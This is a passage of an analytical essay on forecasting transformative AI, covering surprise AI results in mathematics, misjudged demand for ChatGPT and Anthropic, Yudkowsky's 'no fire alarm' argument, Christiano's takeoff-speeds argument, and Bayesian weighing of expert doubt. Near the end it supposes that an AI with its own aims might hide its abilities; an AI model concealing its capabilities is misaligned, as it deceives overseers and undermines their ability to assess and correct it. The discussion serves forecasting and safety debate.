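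The October manuscripts shocked even people who had followed these developments. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, a Czech news report, says that Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, wept when he found solutions to 16 problems he had worked on for years. But few mathematicians were surprised that the Riemann hypothesis was true, because they had predicted this decades earlier. They were wrong about when the answer would come and who would find it.

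Experts are still making forecasts that others can check later. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint he guessed that AI was "pretty far off" from solving the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, because it would have no earlier work to build on. He admitted he might end up sounding foolish.

### Capability and demand

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The company knew what the program could do, since it had offered similar models to developers for months, but it had little idea how many people would want to use it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that employees had bet on the number of users in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million in five days.

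Other people had foreseen the demand before OpenAI did. Jasper, a start-up in Texas, used OpenAI's earlier models to write advertisements and other marketing text, and in October 2022 investors valued it at $1.5 billion. Its founders had correctly anticipated that businesses would pay for AI writing. But ChatGPT soon offered much of the same service for free, and Jasper lost ground to OpenAI and was laying off staff by the following summer.

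Anthropic expected very fast growth and still underestimated it. In May 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned its computing capacity for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, which implied growth of 78% per quarter. In the first quarter they roughly tripled, an annual rate of about 80 times. The plan probably reflected what Anthropic expected, because a shortage of capacity is expensive and embarrassing, although an executive has an obvious reason to boast about growth.

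OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore in the opposite position from Bill Gates, who knew that IBM wanted an operating system before he had one to sell. They had the technology but misjudged the market. The mistake did them little harm, because they already owned the product and could rent more computers when customers arrived. A firm that foresees the demand but depends on someone else's model can lose its advantage very quickly.

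It isn't yet clear who the customers for AI mathematics will be. According to e15, companies and investors hope to use the same combination of AI and proof-checking to guarantee that chips and aircraft software behave as intended, and they expect industries to pay billions of dollars for it.

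## What this history implies for forecasts of transformative AI

Many mathematicians misjudged how soon AI would solve their hardest problems, even though they knew those problems better than anyone. That is some reason to question experts who call transformative AI distant. Yudkowsky thinks such opinions are very weak evidence, because experts tend to say the same thing until just before an advance arrives. Christiano and AI Impacts think large jumps are rare, so they expect people to see years of change before the biggest effects. Both arguments concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. AI might also transform the economy without being that general, or take years to do so after reaching that level.

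### The "no fire alarm" argument

The title of Yudkowsky's essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* refers to an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. The essay reports that a student alone reacted 75% of the time, but one sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm rings, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

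Yudkowsky's argument about AGI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Important advances have very often looked decades away to experts until a few years before they arrived.
2. An advance arrives when the best-informed team is ready, and most experts know less than that team.
3. AGI is no easier to foresee than earlier advances, because nobody knows which pieces are missing.
4. Therefore, experts will probably still disagree about AGI just before it arrives, and anyone who waits for them to agree will prepare too late.

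His evidence for the first premise is weak, because he chose flight and nuclear energy as cases where experts had been wrong. The polls on P versus NP support him better, since the experts nearly all agreed on the answer but had little idea when a proof would come. But five of AI Impacts' ten largest jumps came from projects that anyone could watch. His explanation is that an expert who doesn't see how to make an advance is in the same state of mind whether it is fifty years away or two, and this is more persuasive than his examples.

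The second premise fits nuclear energy well. In 1939 Fermi doubted that a chain reaction was possible, but three months before his reactor ran he knew how to build it, while most other physicists did not. The premise also limits the argument, because the team most likely to profit from AGI may get the warning that outsiders lack. Even that team might get no warning, since Wiles did not foresee his own solution three weeks before he found it.

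For the third premise, Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 researchers who had presented work at two AI conferences in 2015. Some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and on average they gave an even chance of this within 44 years. Others were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which means almost the same thing, and they gave a figure of 121 years. A reader pointed out that the second group had first estimated dates for several particular jobs, and may have kept adding years to stay consistent. Even so, a gap of 77 years suggests that neither answer is very informative.

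Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel of well-known researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Only two replied, both hesitantly. One chose emptying a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and the other a high score on a test of common sense. Yudkowsky concluded that people who can't say what is impossible in two years should not be confident about ten. This is a little unfair, because he asked them to identify the exact limit of what AI could do. A person may not know whether AI will empty a dishwasher in two years but still have good reasons to think that something much harder will take longer.

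Yudkowsky expects people to argue about every milestone, even one they had agreed on. The first impressive thing a computer does is likely to be one whose difficulty people had overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni later proposed a list of "canaries", achievements that would warn of human-level AI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply on a discussion forum, points out that these achievements are useful warnings only if they come well before AGI.

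Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that heads of major AI research groups would still be publishing articles against worries about AGI when it was almost ready. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was probably three to five years away. If they were right, Yudkowsky was wrong about some of the most prominent people in the field. But he also predicted that no sign would produce general agreement that AGI was near, and that has held up so far. Outsiders can dismiss the executives' statements as salesmanship, so even a sincere warning from them can't produce that agreement.

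His practical advice is easier to support than his history, because if preparation takes long enough, it makes sense to start early even when the experts are perfectly calibrated. He borrows an example from Stuart Russell, who says that if astronomers knew aliens would land in thirty years, people would start preparing now. The hospital with confidential records had the same reason to replace its encryption before anyone had built a quantum computer that could break it.

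### The continuity argument

Christiano set out his argument in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated at length. It has four steps:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly less capable one.
2. The slightly less capable AI will be almost as useful.
3. People who stand to profit will therefore invest in it early, leaving little room for a sudden leap.
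4. So AI will change the world substantially over several years before it changes it in a few months.

Christiano made the conclusion measurable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so it would be obvious. He isn't certain of this, and gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

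AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reaches a similar conclusion from the history of technology. It calls the usual rate of large jumps "extremely low" and finds no convincing reason to expect more of them near AGI. At the time, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. Its later investigation found 88, in a sample skewed towards jumps. Large jumps are still rare in any given year of a trend, but the original argument made them seem rarer than they are.

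Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has forerunners but says they are much less useful. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were kites and gliders, not powered aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He says nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. His favourite example is evolution, since chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but haven't got a tenth of the way to the moon. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies will select AI for usefulness at every stage. Alexander compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it set one up, but few companies would overlook something so profitable for long.

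The history of inventions gives Christiano less support on this point than he needs. Coding theorists overlooked Gallager's codes for thirty years, and GCHQ left public-key cryptography unused. The *Stellar Colosseum* experiment suggests that AI companies may also overlook what their existing models can do. When people neglect a useful method for years, its eventual adoption can look like a sudden jump.

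AI Impacts gives a stronger reason to expect continuity in economic value than in technical performance. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets travelled at 500 metres per second, and the best existing guns reached only 100, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach 500. Buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so bullet speed would jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts suggests that nuclear weapons followed this pattern, with an enormous jump in explosive power per kilogram but no obvious jump in explosive power per dollar.

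Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most about AI that improves itself. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objects that feedback can turn a small difference into a huge one, as it does in a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations, but with an average of 1.001 they grow to about 22 billion.

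Alexander doubts the comparison works. Neutrons escape or get absorbed, but an AI doesn't lose the improvements it has made, so any system that can keep improving itself will get there eventually. The important question is how long each improvement takes. Greater intelligence makes the next one easier to find, but the easiest improvements get used up first, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

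Continuous progress can still leave little time to respond. Christiano imagined AI first doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again after six months and once more after three. If each doubling took half as long as the last, all the later ones would happen within a year of the first. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to being able to do all of them. An investor could easily buy shares in that time, but many governments would struggle to pass and enforce a major law.

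### How much expert doubt should count

Bayes' rule shows how much an opinion should change a probability. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that transformative AI is near, and that experts call an advance distant in 90% of cases when it is distant and in 60% of cases when it is near. Imagine 100 such situations. The advance is near in 20 of them, and experts express doubt in 12 of those. It is distant in the other 80, and they express doubt in 72. So if you hear doubt, the chance that the advance is near is

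12 ÷ (12 + 72) ≈ 14%.

Expert doubt has lowered your estimate only from 20% to 14%. An expert warning would have raised it to 50%, because experts of this kind give a warning in 8 of the near cases and 8 of the distant ones, so half of their warnings come in near cases.

The result depends on which experts you ask. People inside the leading project are more likely to know when success is close. They might call a near advance distant only 20% of the time, which would make their doubt much more reassuring. But if they are also raising money, they may often claim that a distant advance is near.

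| Who speaks | Say "distant" when it is distant | Say "distant" when it is near | Chance it is near after "distant" | Chance it is near after "near" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | 90% | 60% | 14% | 50% |
| Frank insiders | 90% | 20% | 5% | 67% |
| Insiders raising money | 50% | 20% | 9% | 29% |

If Yudkowsky is right that doubt is as common when an advance is near as when it is far off, neither doubt nor a warning should change your estimate of how near it is.

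All of these rates are guesses. To measure the 60%, a historian would need a fair sample of advances, with dated opinions from just before each one, which nobody has collected. The superforecasters' low probability for Olympiad gold suggests that the rate may be high for AI, but that was one question.

There is more evidence on false alarms. Fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" innovations arrived on time, and most of the expert forecasts that Mullins checked had not come true even late. If experts call a distant advance distant only 70% of the time, and still call a near one distant 60% of the time, their doubt lowers the 20% prior to 18% and their warning raises it only to 25%. However, these forecasters were often listing technologies they expected, so they may have raised more false alarms than experts asked about a single technology.

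It is also a mistake to treat each expert's doubt as separate evidence. If ten outside experts reached their doubts independently, the 20% chance would fall to 0.4%. But experts read the same papers and talk to each other, and all ten could be unaware of the same unpublished result, so their doubts may be little more evidence than one expert's.

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Technology Forecasting* that critics often show why one method will fail, although a goal needs only one method to succeed. Rutherford, for example, was right that proton beams were an inefficient way to get energy from atoms, but he didn't foresee the chain reaction. If a technology has ten possible routes, each with an independent 10% chance of working, an expert would be right to doubt each one, but the chance that at least one works is about 65%.

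Doubts about a technology deserve much more weight when they apply to every way of building it, either because of a law of physics or because all the methods share an obstacle. Shannon's limit, for example, applies to every code, including those nobody had invented when he proved it. No comparable theorem is known to rule out transformative AI, so a sceptic has to argue that some obstacle will block all the likely approaches for a long time.

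### Mathematics, nuclear energy or ordinary industry

A forecaster choosing the rates for Bayes' rule needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to AI to base a forecast on. People can usually find a class that supports their view. Alexander calls the resulting arguments "reference class tennis" and parodies them by claiming that AI must be slow because its computers have hard shells like turtles, or fast because it is dangerous like a tiger. Three comparisons deserve more serious attention.

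| If AI is like | When it will come | How suddenly | Who will have warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Very hard to say | One idea may be enough | Almost nobody |
| Nuclear energy | Hard to say until someone finds a workable route | Suddenly for outsiders | The project and its government |
| Ordinary industry | Trends give a rough guide | Gradually | Investors, customers and regulators |

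AI resembles mathematics in that software consists largely of ideas, which can spread around the world in a day. A better training method could be useful at once, without a new factory. But unlike a proof, which fails if one step is unsound, a model with many flaws can still earn billions of dollars, so companies sell imperfect versions along the way. Large models also need chips and electricity, which take years to supply. AI Impacts adds that easy copying doesn't create a jump by itself, because a new program normally replaces a slightly worse one that people have already copied just as widely.

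As with nuclear energy, secrecy can hide progress in AI. Outsiders can't test unreleased models, such as the one OpenAI used to produce its 722 mathematical manuscripts. Yudkowsky expects prototypes to be much more advanced than products, and thinks there is a significant chance that outsiders will see few signs of AGI before it exists.

This matters more when progress is faster. If the best unreleased model is six months ahead of the best public one and AI's ability, on some measure, doubles every two years, the public model has 84% of the unreleased model's ability. If ability doubles every six months, the public model has half.

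However, AI companies need investors and customers and compete for credit, so they have reasons to reveal more than the Manhattan Project did. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also reject the comparison in *AGI is not a milestone*, arguing that no particular level of ability marks the arrival of AGI and that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world. People can easily tell whether a bomb has exploded, but they already disagree about whether existing models count as AGI. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, AGI may not arrive on a single day that could surprise outsiders.

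AI today seems to most resemble an ordinary industry. The largest firms have publicly committed hundreds of billions of dollars, and many people publish forecasts of what those firms will achieve. In the 2021 debate, Christiano attributed surprises such as AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, partly to how little anyone had spent on the problem. He expected fewer surprises once AI became a huge industry.

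This comparison is limited because the products of earlier industries did not do the research for the next generation. Transistor counts long doubled about every eighteen months, but humans did the engineering throughout. Yudkowsky points out that minds running a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he sees no reason why the doubling time should stay at eighteen months if such minds did the research. Building and testing the chips would still take time, so the whole process could not become a million times faster. Still, a trend produced by human researchers may not continue once AI does most of the research.

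None of the three comparisons is good enough to use alone. Industry is probably the best guide to spending and steady product improvement, mathematics to the arrival of new methods, and nuclear energy to what outsiders can know about the leading projects.

### Dates, jumps and preparation

The main lesson about dates is that forecasts should cover a wider range. Experts expected Olympiad gold later than it came, but Kahn and Wiener, Musk and *AI 2027* all gave dates that were too early. A forecaster who moves every date earlier because of Fermi's example will repeat their mistake.

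Suppose someone's central estimate is that transformative AI is 20 years away, and that estimate is as likely to be too high by any given factor as too low. The chance of an early arrival then depends heavily on how large the errors tend to be, even if the central estimate stays at 20 years.

| Range with an 80% chance of being right | Chance within 10 years | Chance of more than 40 years |
|---|---|---|
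| 15 to 27 years | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 to 40 years | 10% | 10% |
| 7 to 60 years | 21% | 21% |

Very early and very late arrivals both become more likely. The early one often matters more to someone deciding whether to prepare. If ten years of preparation costs a twentieth of the harm it would prevent, it is worth starting when the chance of needing it within ten years is above 5%. That person should therefore start now under either of the two wider ranges in the table and wait under the narrowest.

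The chance of a sudden jump is a separate question from the date, since someone could expect transformative AI in 2030 after years of steady change or in 2060 after a single discovery. Around the time of the debate, forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's gradual version a 69% chance, close to his own figure. Yudkowsky's forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad gave the actual outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano's did. If a twofold difference carried over fully to the speed of takeoff, Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast one would rise to one in two. Very little of it probably should carry over, because Alexander couldn't say how the contest was connected to the rest of the debate.

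AI progress may seem sudden to people even if every measured trend is smooth. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about it, and in the year it rises from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Something similar happened with OpenAI's early language models. Their scores on a standard test of predicting text roughly continued the existing trend, but nobody could tell from the trend which new abilities would appear at which score. So a forecaster may predict the next score correctly and still be surprised by what the model can do.

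Yudkowsky also doubts that weaker AI would show up in economic growth, the measure Christiano chose. Regulators might keep useful systems off the market for years, as they could with self-driving cars, and an AI with its own aims might hide its abilities. So slow growth is only limited evidence that no large change is coming.

Who will be prepared for transformative AI depends on when it arrives and how quickly it develops. In a gradual takeoff, governments could become involved, researchers could test systems slightly less capable than people before facing more capable ones, and no single organisation would control the outcome. In a sudden takeoff, the leading team would have far more control, but it would have to get its safety methods right without first testing them on similar systems.

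*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that the best outcome may be for AGI to come soon but gradually. Others warn that gradual change has its own dangers, because the world could change so much along the way that earlier plans no longer fit.

The people who profit from a breakthrough may not need to predict it very well. Netscape and Huawei used mathematics that others had already published, and Anthropic could look for more computing power when demand exceeded its plan. A firm that can change course in months can wait for clearer signs, but a government that needs five years to train inspectors, pass laws and build secure facilities has to begin while experts still disagree.
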